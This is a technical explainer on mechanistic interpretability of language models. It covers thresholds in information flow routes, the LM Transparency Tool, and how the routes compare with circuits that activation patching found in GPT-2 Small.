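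The even share is only a rough guide, because heads rarely spread their attention evenly. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token moves about the same amount of information at position 1,000 as at position 15. As texts get longer, a fixed threshold drops the heads that gather information from many positions.

A feed-forward block's even share is 0.5, so it can pass a threshold of 0.04 by contributing only a twelfth of that share, whereas a head vector at position 15 of GPT-2 Small needs seven times its even share. Ferrando and Voita's untested idea of using separate thresholds would address this imbalance.

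### What a local cut misses

The search judges each edge only against the others that enter the same node, which causes errors in both directions.

The experimental version can discard most of what a node contains. Suppose the residual connection scores 0.22 and 20 sub-edges score 0.039 each. At τ = 0.04, all 20 sub-edges fall below the threshold, although together they make up 78% of the node. If ten come from each of two tokens, the general algorithm still keeps them, because it adds up the heads before applying the threshold and gets two edges of 0.39. The experimental version drops them, then rescales the residual connection from 0.22 to 1, so someone looking at the graph would conclude that the attention block did nothing at this point. Real nodes are unlikely to be this extreme, but something similar could happen when many heads each pick up a little information about the topic or language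 of a text, for example.

Thresholding can also keep edges that hardly matter. Suppose that information passes through four tokens in turn to reach the final "to", and that each of the four edges scores 0.05. All four edges are kept at τ = 0.04. Multiplying their scores, as ALTI does, gives this chain a share of 0.00000625 of the final representation. A direct edge with a score of 0.039 would be removed, even though its share is more than 6,000 times as large. Once the search reaches a distant token, it usually follows that token's residual stream down to the embedding and adds feed-forward blocks and heads along the way, as it did for "is" in the toy graph.

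Multiplying the scores along each path and applying the threshold to the product would remove such chains, but it would also bring back ALTI's multiplication through the layers, which has its own problems when many paths lead to the same token. The local rule avoids this multiplication, but an edge's presence in the graph then shows only that the edge mattered to the node it enters and that this node is connected to the prediction, not how much the edge contributed to the prediction.

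### The published thresholds

Ferrando and Voita used three values of τ and gave no rule for choosing them:

- 0.04 for the graphs they drew for GPT-2 Small and for OPT-125m, a model from Meta with the same number of layers and heads
- 0.03 for counting how often each head of GPT-2 Small appears in the routes
- 0.01 for the same count in Llama 2-7B, and for the graphs they drew for that model

A small change in τ can change the counts substantially. Ferrando and Voita treat a head as active in a prediction if at least one of its sub-edges is in the routes, so a head just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Suppose one head always scores 0.035, while another scores 0.06 for half of the prompts and zero for the rest. At τ = 0.03, the first head is active in every prompt and the second in half of them. At τ = 0.04, the first is never active and looks irrelevant, while the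 second is still active in half of the prompts. Some of the results for Llama 2 avoid this problem because they average the importances over the full graph, without a threshold.

Nobody appears to have published a study that varies τ with the original importance score and reports how the routes change. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Sparse or Dense?*, adapting the method to estimate how much of a model's computation a prediction needs. They traced next-word predictions for 5,000 Wikipedia passages, averaging 20 words, in 13 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, using 15 thresholds from 0.0000001 to 1. For each resulting graph, they set every edge outside it to zero and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those of the full model.

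As the graph grew, the error fell roughly in proportion, and no small graph suddenly became good enough. At one intermediate threshold, the graphs for OLMo2-7B contained 30% of all edges on average, which was enough to recover the model's most likely next token but not the rest of its predictions. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that these models generally compute densely, and that the highest-scoring edges are often not enough to reproduce the output.

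Kervadec and colleagues' experiment does not directly test Ferrando and Voita's thresholds, because it uses a different importance score. They found that the original score was a poor guide to which edges preserve the predicted probabilities, so they used the L1 length of each vector instead. Their thresholds are therefore lengths rather than shares of a node, and a τ of 0.01 in their experiment is not comparable to a τ of 0.01 in the routes.

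They also found that the size of graph needed varies widely between predictions. For some passages, a small part of the graph gave an almost perfect reconstruction, while others needed nearly all of it. Predictions of rare words tended to need more edges, as did predictions the model was unsure about, although the link with uncertainty was weak. A threshold that captures most of what matters for one prompt may therefore miss much of it for another, even in the same model.

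### Growing the graph to a fixed size

A few months later, in May, the same group reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) replaced the threshold with a fixed number of edges, chosen in advance. Their new search also starts at the final representation. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge among all those entering any node already reached, and it stops when the graph has the required size. They also made the scores shares again by dividing the length of each vector by the total length of all the vectors entering the same node.

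They applied this to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1% of the edges were now enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% to reproduce the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Adding more edges improved the match only slowly. This paper reports pervasive sparse computation, which the January paper had reported no evidence of.

Given the same scores, the new search produces nearly the same graphs as a threshold. It adds an edge that scores below τ only when no available edge scores above τ, and just before it does, its graph is exactly the one that the threshold search would return. In the toy graph, the new search reaches the 10 edges kept at τ = 0.10 and later the 16 kept at τ = 0.04. The main difference is that it also produces graphs in between, such as one with 13 edges, that no threshold produces.

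The new scores probably matter more. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a threshold on absolute length disproportionately removes edges from the early layers. When Kervadec and colleagues compared vectors only within a node, early and early-middle layers contained 80% of the edges in the 0.1% graphs. The second study also used longer passages and a partly different set of models, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the scores. Still, the results show that the estimated size of the important part of a model can depend heavily on the details of the selection method.

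For a text of 100 tokens, Kervadec and colleagues count 5,022,103 edges in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, so the small core, at 0.1% of the edges, would still have about 5,000. Attention makes up more than 99% of the full graph but only about half of this core, with residual connections making up 30% and feed-forward blocks 20%. A person could not take in a drawing of 5,000 edges, so a graph that reproduces the model's output may have to be different from one that is easy to read.

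A fixed size makes it easier to compare prompts and models, since each graph contains the same fraction of the possible edges. But the relative size then can't reflect that some predictions need more computation than others. A fixed threshold lets the size vary, but the size then depends partly on the number of heads and the length of the text.

### Keeping the strongest few edges at each step

*Attention as a Routing Graph* uses a simpler rule. It keeps the 15 highest-scoring attention connections into the answer position, then the 15 highest into each position those come from, and so on for four steps. For sentences like the running prompt, this gives an average of 195 connections in GPT-2 Small.

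This rule does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it needs no adjustment for a model with more heads. It would also keep many of the 20 sub-edges at 0.039 that a threshold of 0.04 discards. But it keeps 15 connections even where only one matters, and drops the sixteenth even if it is almost as strong as the first.

The paper tested different settings on a task in which GPT-2 Small continues a repeated pattern. Switching off the selected connections should damage the prediction more than switching off random ones. This difference was unreliable with the top 5 connections at each step but stable with 10 or more. It also disappeared when the score threshold was too high. In long prompts, a fixed number of connections and steps will eventually cover too little, so text length is a problem for this rule too.

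### A threshold that depends on position

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adjust the threshold to the token's position. Like information flow routes, their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass and no altered prompts, but it traces why a head attended to a particular token, which the routes leave out.

It starts from the components that directly push the model towards the right answer. For a head that attends strongly from "to" to "Mary", it works roughly as follows:

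1. Combine the head's query and key matrices into one matrix and split this matrix into pairs of directions. The head computes its attention scores by comparing the stream at "to" along one direction of each pair with the stream at "Mary" along the other.
2. Break the stream at "to" down into the outputs of all earlier components, and measure what each component writes along each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has about 7,500 of them.
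3. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight on "Mary", taking into account that the softmax makes all the tokens compete for the same total.
4. Remove the candidates from the calculation, starting with the strongest, until the attention weight falls below τ. The removed candidates become edges in the graph.
5. Do the same for the stream at "Mary" and the other source tokens, then continue with the earlier heads that wrote the signals.

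Here τ is a limit on an attention weight. A fixed value would make little sense, since a weight of 0.1 is ordinary when there are ten tokens to choose from and remarkable when there are a thousand. Franco and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by $d$, the number of tokens available at that position, which gives 1 for a head that attends evenly. They plotted the distribution of these products for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. In all three it had a bend, or knee, between 1.5 and 2.5. Most weights lay below it, and a long tail of unusually large ones lay above. This led them to the rule

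$$\tau(d) = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad 1.5 \le k \le 2.5$$

With $k$ = 2.5, the threshold is 0.18 at the end of the 14-token running prompt and 0.025 at position 100. At the first two positions it is greater than 1, so no attention weight can reach it. A lower $k$ gives larger graphs. Franco and colleagues used 2.5 for English sentences like the running prompt and 1.5 for an experiment that also included Spanish, French and Portuguese. They call the rule a heuristic and say its effect in other settings is unclear.

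For the English sentences in GPT-2 Small, the graphs had an average of 85 components and 154 edges. They fell into two clear groups according to which name came first. In both groups, the same name mover head copies the right name to the end of the sentence, but it finds that name in different ways. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, as in the running prompt, the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The routes could show the same head carrying the name in both cases, but they would probably not show this difference.

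The descriptions are less certain than the graphs. One language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also stops at feed-forward blocks. If a block produces an important signal, ACC++ does not trace what caused the block to produce it, whereas the routes continue through the block to whatever makes up its input.

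One could adapt the position-dependent rule to the routes by dividing $k$ by the number of vectors that enter a node. The published threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a $k$ of about 7 at position 15 of GPT-2 Small. The same $k$ would give a threshold of 0.0023 at position 100 of Llama 2-7B, less than a quarter of the value Ferrando and Voita used for that model. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear whether the extra edges kept by the lower threshold would reveal anything useful or only make the graphs harder to read.

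## What does the interactive tool show?

The LM Transparency Tool, which Tufanov and colleagues wrote for viewing the routes, lets users adjust the threshold in a web browser and see how the graph changes. This is helpful because the graph can change a lot with the threshold. Meta's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024), a hosted copy that needs no installation, dates from February 2024. The developers presented the tool that August at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

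### One session

A user picks GPT-2 from a menu, types the running prompt and runs the model. The tool draws one column per token, with the layers stacked upwards. Circles represent the residual stream after each block, purple squares represent feed-forward blocks, and green lines represent attention edges. Each column has a triangle at the top, and clicking the one above the final "to" draws the routes behind the prediction "Mary". Clicking another triangle switches to the prediction at that position without running the model again.

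In Tufanov and colleagues' examples with DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the routes spread over many tokens for some predictions and stay narrow for others. The threshold can cause part of this difference because it is stricter at later positions. Users can lower the threshold in the "Graph" menu to check whether a narrow route stays narrow.

Clicking a green line shows which head is mostly responsible for the connection, along with the importances of the other heads. The user can then open two maps for a head, one of its attention and one of its contributions. Suppose that a head has these values at the final "to":

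| Source token | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "When" | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "Mary" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The 12 other tokens together | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.06 |

These numbers are invented, but heads often put most of their attention on a token whose vector is close to zero. The attention map would suggest that this head draws mainly on "When". The contribution map shows the importance of each sub-edge, and here nearly everything the head added came from "Mary". Attention weights also add up to 1 even for a head that does nothing useful at this position, while contributions add up to the head's importance at that node. An idle head therefore has a nearly blank contribution map, though its attention map can show weights as large as any other head's.

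Clicking a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most to the feed-forward block's output. According to Tufanov and colleagues, earlier viewers either ignored neurons or listed the ones with the highest activations. Sorting by activation can give a different list, because a neuron's contribution also depends on the length of its vector. For example, a neuron with an activation of 6 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.6, while a neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 2. Sorting by activation would rank the first neuron higher, even though it contributes less.

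A short list of top contributors could mislead, though, since hundreds of small contributions could outweigh the few at the top. Katz and Belinkov (2023) give a similar warning about *VISIT*, an earlier viewer that also hides weakly active neurons. They cannot rule out that the hidden neurons matter, so their graphs might mislead.

### Turning vectors into words

The tool also shows what information travelled along the routes, using vocabulary projection. This method treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final representation, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, and lists the words with the highest scores. Researchers call this the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream. Clicking a circle shows the list for the stream at that point, and clicking through a column's circles from bottom to top shows how the highest-scoring words change with depth.

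The user can choose whether to apply the final layer normalisation first. Its learned scaling can change the order of the words because it multiplies each coordinate by a different factor, whereas dividing every coordinate by the same standard deviation would leave the order unchanged.

The tool also projects updates, meaning the vectors that blocks, heads and neurons add to the stream. This amounts to direct logit attribution for every word in the vocabulary at once. The update promotes the words with the largest positive numbers and suppresses those with the most negative.

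Tufanov and colleagues give two examples from OPT-125m. In the first, the model has to complete the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732. The feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32, which pushes the model towards an end date later than the start date. In the second, neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 5 suppress the input token. The importance score cannot show either effect because it measures only how much a vector adds to the stream. The projection complements the score by describing the content of the update.

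But it is easy to read too much into the lists. Even a random vector has highest-scoring words, so a list is evidence only when its words clearly belong together, as the numbers above 32 do. Like direct logit attribution, the projection also covers only the direct effect on the output. For example, some heads write a signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. No word in the vocabulary stands for that signal, so the list for these heads could look like noise even though the prediction depends on them. Katz and Belinkov also caution that researchers are still examining projection methods.

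Depth causes another problem. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into scores, but Llama and Mistral models have a separate matrix for each. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, describe a different viewer and report that in such models the early layers are much more readable with the input matrix. The LM Transparency Tool projects onto the output vocabulary at every depth, so a meaningless list near the bottom of Llama 2 may only mean that the matrix is the wrong one for that layer. InTraVisTo's default is to blend the two matrices. At layer $l$ of $L$ it uses

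$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

which is an equal mixture halfway up. This is a simple fix, and nothing guarantees that the model's own representations change at the same steady rate.

Finally, a word can appear in a projection without deciding the answer. Brunello and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write 13843234 backwards. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the last 3. At the position of the first wrong digit, they found the correct "8" in the output of a feed-forward block four layers from the top, but the model wrote "3". When they replaced part of the internal vector with the embedding of "8", the model produced all eight digits in the right order, followed by an extra 3.

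The LM Transparency Tool can't change a vector and rerun the model. Even if it could, forcing an "8" into the residual stream would probably make the model write "8" regardless of what caused the mistake, so the repair wouldn't establish that the mistake arose in this block.

### Installing the tool and adding a model

The interface uses Streamlit, a Python framework for web applications, with a custom component that draws the graph. The tool reads the model's activations during a forward pass through hooks from the TransformerLens library. It computes vocabulary projections and the importances within a layer only when the user clicks on something.

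GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 are available in the tool by default. Tufanov and colleagues designed it for one machine and say that models spread over several might not work. They tested models with up to 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 60 gigabytes for its parameters alone.

Researchers who want to process many prompts can use Python instead of the interface. They load a model, run it on a sentence and call `build_full_graph` with a threshold, which returns the graph for analysis.

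Meta's *LLM Transparency Tool*, the project's documentation, describes three ways of adding a model, depending on how much TransformerLens already knows about it:

- If TransformerLens supports the model, the user adds its name to a configuration file.
- For a fine-tuned version of a supported model, the user adds the official name and the location of the new weights.
- For any other model, the user has to write a version of the tool's `TransparentLlm` class, which tells the tool where to find the activations, and change the application to use it.

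The third route is the obstacle for newer architectures, and Meta no longer seems to be working on the tool. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the *llm-transparency-tool* repository as inactive in May 2026. The last change was about a year old, and nobody had opened an issue or proposed a change in the previous 30 days. People were apparently still finding the repository, which had 1,237 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). The hosted demo was still running in September 2025. The code's licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) lets anyone take it over, but only for non-commercial purposes.

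### The uses its developers had in mind

Tufanov and colleagues proposed using the tool to find components that amplify biases, to inspect a model when it gets facts wrong, to check whether it computes or has memorised the answer to a mathematical question, and to see whether desired and undesired behaviour take different routes through the model. They suggested these uses for generating or checking hypotheses, and did not study any of them.

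Facts have received the most attention. Researchers have used the routes to study factual recall in OLMo-7B, for example, and others have studied facts with related measures. In *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at systems that retrieve documents before answering. Such a system can retrieve the right passage but not use it, so the researchers traced how much each token of the context contributes to the output, layer by layer, and used this to estimate whether the answer is based on the retrieved text.

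Strong flow from the relevant words does not guarantee a true answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the vectors that attention moves from the subject of a question to the last token in Llama-3-8B. For one class of false answers, the flow in the middle layers was as strong as for correct ones. A model may recall something closely associated with the subject and still be wrong. The paper did not test the importance score directly, but a route from the subject to the answer would presumably look as convincing for these false answers as for correct ones.

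It is harder to tell from routes alone whether a model memorised an answer or computed it, because both kinds of answer can pass through the same tokens and blocks. The war example suggests that the projection might help. A block that had memorised the end of one particular war would probably promote one year, whereas the block in OPT-125m promotes the whole range above 32. Confirming that the answer is computed would require varying the starting year and checking that the promoted range moves with it.

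No published study seems to have used the routes to find biased components or to compare desired with undesired behaviour. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest result on separate pathways. It found that a model's internal signals of whether an answer is true arise in two ways, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that draws on the answer alone. It doesn't show that true and false answers produce differently shaped routes.

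### Later viewers

The clearest extension of the routes beyond ordinary text is *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026), which applies the scores to two models that read and write music as text, and has a demo page. The models had to name the root of the last chord in a phrase that returns to its home key. In A major, for instance, the chords A, B minor and E should lead back to A.

For each phrase, Yu and Xia added up the heads, then computed how much each token contributed to every later token in each layer. They selected connections with Auto-Emergence, an algorithm from Xu and colleagues. It works much like the fixed-size search that Kervadec and colleagues used, but stops only when it has included every input token. Unlike a graph in the LM Transparency Tool, the result therefore can't leave out irrelevant tokens. The order in which the algorithm adds tokens indicates which ones matter.

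The selected connections made up 1.7% of all connections between different tokens in ChatMusician, a model based on Llama 2, and 5.3% in the much smaller MuPT. Switching them off made 83% of ChatMusician's correct answers wrong, and 88% of MuPT's. Switching off the same number of random connections changed almost nothing, which shows that the scores pick out connections far more important than average. But this is a weak test, because most connections in such a model carry very little. A comparison with, for example, the connections with the highest attention weights would be more demanding.

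InTraVisTo draws a similar flow diagram but does not build on the routes. It measures contributions by Euclidean length, averages attention over all heads and multiplies the shares through the layers, so the width of a band estimates the contribution to the final prediction. The LM Transparency Tool shows individual heads, but its edges give only local scores. Other developers have moved from viewing models to editing them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical interface for locating and editing facts in a model, with a design that follows the older LM-Debugger.

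The circuit viewers that researchers use now differ more fundamentally, because their nodes are smaller. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists circuit-tracer, which works with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward block. From the block's input $h$ it computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

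where $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and $\hat{h}$ approximates the block's output. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature, which ideally corresponds to a single concept. The graph then links features to features. At the second "John", the LM Transparency Tool has one circle per block for everything the stream contains, while a feature graph could have one node for a male name and another for a repeated name.

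This extra detail requires training a transcoder for every layer, and the graph describes an approximation of the model, whereas the routes need no training and split up the vectors that the model computed. Neuronpedia also hosts the OpenMOSS group's version of circuit tracing, which traces how the comparison of queries and keys determines where a head attends. The routes take this step as given. Another viewer on the site, from OpenAI, displays models with sparse weights, in which most possible connections are absent from the start.

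## Do the routes contain the circuits that patching had found?

Ferrando and Voita tested their method on two tasks for which other researchers had already used patching to find circuits in GPT-2 Small. One is indirect object identification, the task in the running prompt. The other is completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. For each task, they recorded every head's activation frequency, the share of prompts in which the head appears in the routes at τ = 0.03. If the importance score works, heads from the known circuits should have high frequencies.

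### The heads behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven classes. Four of these are the duplicate-token heads that detect the repeated "John", the S-inhibition heads that steer later heads away from it, the name movers that copy "Mary", and the backup name movers. The other three classes do the following in the running prompt:

- Previous-token heads work at "went", the word after the first "John", and copy the name into that word's stream.
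- Induction heads work at the second "John". They attend to "went", whose stream now contains "John", and so provide another signal of the repetition.
- Negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the score of the name they attend to.

The routes consisted largely of heads from this circuit. They also contained several heads outside it with activation frequencies close to 1. Ferrando and Voita call these heads generic because they seem to contribute to predictions of any kind. They plot the comparison but don't report how many of the circuit's 26 heads appeared in the routes.

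### Subtracting the generic heads

To isolate the heads specific to the task, Ferrando and Voita also traced prompts from a contrastive template with three different names, like the altered prompt with "Alice". They then subtracted each head's frequency on these prompts from its frequency on the originals. The numbers below are invented, but they show how this works:

| Head | Frequency, repeated name | Frequency, three names | Difference |
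|---|---|---|---|
| Generic head | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Previous-token head | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Name mover | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the real data, the subtraction removed the generic heads, which suggests that patching had left them out because they do the same thing in both kinds of sentence. It also removed the previous-token heads, although they belong to the patching circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to the task, and count this as an advantage of their method over patching.

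But the two methods may be measuring different things here. A previous-token head copies the preceding word whether or not a name occurs twice, so it is active in both templates. The copy affects the answer only if the same name appears again and an induction head uses the copy. Patching can detect this dependence. A frequency records only whether the head wrote enough to pass the threshold, so it doesn't show the dependence or any difference between the two templates in how far the head exceeds the threshold.

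Patching finds the previous-token heads only with a suitable contrasting prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names. If they had replaced only the second "John" with "Alice", everything before that word would have stayed the same, including the stream at "went", because information travels only forwards. Patching a previous-token head at "went" would then have swapped its output for an identical vector, so the head would have looked irrelevant.

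Patching with contrastive prompts can also miss heads that the model relies on heavily. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied how a small Qwen2 model completes sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". Their contrastive prompts reversed the tenses but kept the verb. Patching led them to two heads that favour past-tense words, but disabling these heads hardly changed the rank of the correct verb. When they instead disabled three heads that promote the verb itself, whatever its tense, the past-tense verbs fell by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking. One of these three heads, which patching had missed because both prompts needed it, had a high activation frequency in the routes for both English and Chinese sentences.

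### A year after 1732

The second circuit comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023). They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured how much more probability it gave to endings above 32 than to the other endings. The average difference over 10,000 prompts was 81.7 percentage points.

Their circuit consists mainly of seven attention heads, which carry the last two digits of the start year to the last position, and the last four feed-forward blocks, which raise the scores of larger numbers there. They found these parts by patching in activations from prompts whose start year ended in 01, such as 1701.

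Ferrando and Voita found that the heads from this circuit were among the most important in the routes, along with many others. They then traced two contrastive templates. With 01 as the ending, the frequencies hardly changed and all the heads important for the original prompts remained so, but with 00, the greater-than heads became less important.

They argue that this is expected. Given 1701, the model must still predict a later year, so it still needs the greater-than heads, and a contrast that doesn't change the task shouldn't single out the heads that perform it. They say their result for 01 contradicts the original paper, and they interpret the different results for 01 and 00 as a sign that patching is fragile and subjective, because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

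### Why the original researchers chose 01

When they chose 01, Hanna and colleagues expected a patched component to keep favouring later years, but later than 01 instead of later than 32, which would make the model's error larger. Like Ferrando and Voita, they think the model still performs the comparison after 1701. The two groups disagree on whether a contrast should remove the operation or only change the number it works on.

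Suppose that patching makes the model treat 1732 as 1701 and spread its probability evenly over the endings 02 to 99. Of these 98 endings, 67 are above 32 and 31 are not, so a perfect difference of 100 percentage points would fall to about 37. The actual drop should be larger, because GPT-2 gives more probability to years soon after the start year, and most years soon after 1701 come before 1732. When Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 prompts to the circuit and the normal prompts to the rest of the model, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones.

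The greater-than heads therefore matter a great deal under this contrast, even though their activation frequency hardly changes. A head that copies "32" in one prompt and "01" in the other writes a vector of roughly the same size both times, and the routes depend on that size. But the heads carry the information that makes the two predictions differ, so a defender of patching can say that the routes missed a real difference.

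Tokenization is another possible explanation for the 00 result. GPT-2 normally splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", but it has a single token for 1700, as it does for other multiples of 100. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years for this reason. An ordinary prompt with 1700 has no separate "00" for the greater-than heads to attend to. Forcing the split into "17" and "00" would avoid this, but ordinary training text would not have contained that pair of tokens. Ferrando and Voita do not discuss the problem.

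Their own explanation also seems unlikely because the two tasks are so similar. After 1701, 98 of the 100 possible endings are later than the start year, and after 1700, 99 are. It would be surprising if one extra valid ending made the comparison much less necessary. One could test the token-based explanation by using a start year like 1950, which is also a single token but rules out about half of the endings. If the greater-than heads became less important for 1950 too, the tokens would be the likely cause.

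Ferrando and Voita compared only routes and did not patch with either template. The outcome of their subtraction changed with the template, but this doesn't show that patching gives different results for 01 and 00.

The paper's broader point that patching depends on a human choice is correct, and researchers who use patching say so too. Conmy and colleagues found that automated methods were very sensitive to the choice of replacement activations. One of these methods, ACDC, did poorly on two tiny models built to run known algorithms, but recovered both circuits perfectly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

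The defender replies that the contrast defines the question. Patching with 01 tests what makes the model choose years after 1732 in particular, while patching with an unrelated sentence would test what makes it produce a year at all. These questions have different answers, so different results are a problem only if a researcher reports the answer to one as the answer to the other. Tracing a single prompt requires no contrast because it only identifies what contributed to a representation. But anyone who wants to know which of those contributions belong to a particular task has to choose a contrast, as Ferrando and Voita did when they subtracted frequencies.

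The comparison also covers only part of the circuit. Ferrando and Voita counted attention heads, which in this task mainly deliver the start year, while the feed-forward blocks compute "greater than". The head frequencies therefore don't show whether the routes single out those blocks.

### Other models

Ferrando and Voita repeated both tasks on OPT-125m and found similar routes. Their evidence is one drawn example for each task and model at τ = 0.04. The similarity suggests that the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of GPT-2, but it can't show that the two models use the same heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained models.

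Zhang and colleagues give stronger evidence from a different model. They traced 50 English and 50 Chinese sentences about indirect objects in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, also with τ at 0.03. How often each head was activated in English correlated at 0.72 with how often it was activated in Chinese. When they patched the same model, they found a circuit that was largely the same for both languages and much like the one in GPT-2. The two methods therefore led to the same main finding, although Zhang and colleagues note that the routes tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits.

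A control comparison between the English sentences and the unrelated past-tense task still gave a correlation of 0.48. So a good part of the agreement between any two sets of routes probably comes from heads that are active for almost any text.

### A hundred times faster than exact patching

Ferrando and Voita report a speedup over ACDC from 8 minutes to 5 seconds, but ACDC's running time varies a lot with the setup. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), ACDC often took hours to find one circuit.

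ACDC measures the effect of each edge with a separate run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimated all the effects at once. If $e$ is the activation on an edge and $L$ is the measure of the model's behaviour, the estimated effect of patching that edge is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\mathrm{altered}} - e_{\mathrm{original}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

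The first factor is the change that patching would make to the activation. The second is the slope of $L$, or how strongly $L$ responds to a small change in that activation. This method, called edge attribution patching, needs one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations and one backward pass to get all the slopes.

It assumes that the slope stays the same from the original activation to the altered one, which is often wrong. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on a task about completing documentation for Python code. Even so, Syed and colleagues recovered the known circuits better with this method than with ACDC on two of three tasks. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved the estimates by averaging the slope over five steps between the two prompts, which in theory takes about five times as much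 computation.

*CircuitKIT* compares the running times of these approximations with ACDC's on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using 256 prompts to find the circuit and another 256 to evaluate it. Including the evaluation, edge attribution patching took 66 seconds, the version with averaged slopes took 87, and ACDC took 3,322. Edge attribution patching, the simplest of the approximations, was therefore about 50 times faster than ACDC.

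Ferrando and Voita cite this line of work but do not time their method against it. Their method needs one fewer forward pass and one fewer backward pass per prompt than a gradient-based method, so it is probably a few times faster at most.

### How much overlap proves

The overlap with the known circuits is some evidence that the importance score is related to the model's behaviour. The score uses neither the correct answer nor an altered prompt, yet it is high for many of the heads that researchers had identified by intervening on the model.

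But large routes can overlap with the circuit by chance. The indirect-object circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so a method that selected 60 heads at random would include about 11 of the circuit's heads on average. To judge how far the overlap exceeds chance, we would need to know how many heads the routes contain and how many of those belong to the circuit.

A direct test would leave the selected part of the model intact, replace everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three different names. The right name's average lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10 points, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues ran everything outside their circuit on the 01 prompts, and the circuit kept 89.5% of the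 original performance. Ferrando and Voita ran no such test on the routes, as Hanna and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

That 2024 paper also shows why one can't infer faithfulness from overlap. It compares GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the country of a capital city with its circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their node overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, is 0.58. The category circuit kept 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit kept only 20% on categories. Faithfulness can vary this much at the same overlap because some components matter far more than others. For instance, a circuit that contains most of the right heads can still fail without the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which is often crucial.

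Conversely, in *CircuitKIT*, the method CD-T found a circuit that passed two faithfulness tests even though its 15 top-ranked components included none of the known indirect-object heads.

The known circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that removing certain sets of heads affected their circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 points of the lead, so the model must use something the circuit leaves out. An extra head in the routes could therefore be a contributor that patching missed, or it could write a large vector that has no effect on the answer. Ferrando and Voita's comparison can't distinguish these cases because they did not disable the extra heads and check whether "Mary" lost its lead.

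## Do large contributions mark what causes the output?

A head can write a large vector into the residual stream without affecting the answer, because later parts of the model respond only to some directions. Suppose the stream has just two coordinates, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" equals the second one. Two vectors enter the final node, and their sum is (30, 1):

| Vector | Proximity | Importance | Contribution to the lead |
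|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) | 30 | 0.97 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

At τ = 0.04, the search keeps the first vector and drops the second, although the second supplies all of the lead for "Mary". Deleting the first would leave "Mary" ahead. In a real model, deleting it would probably widen the lead, because the final normalisation would then divide by a smaller number.

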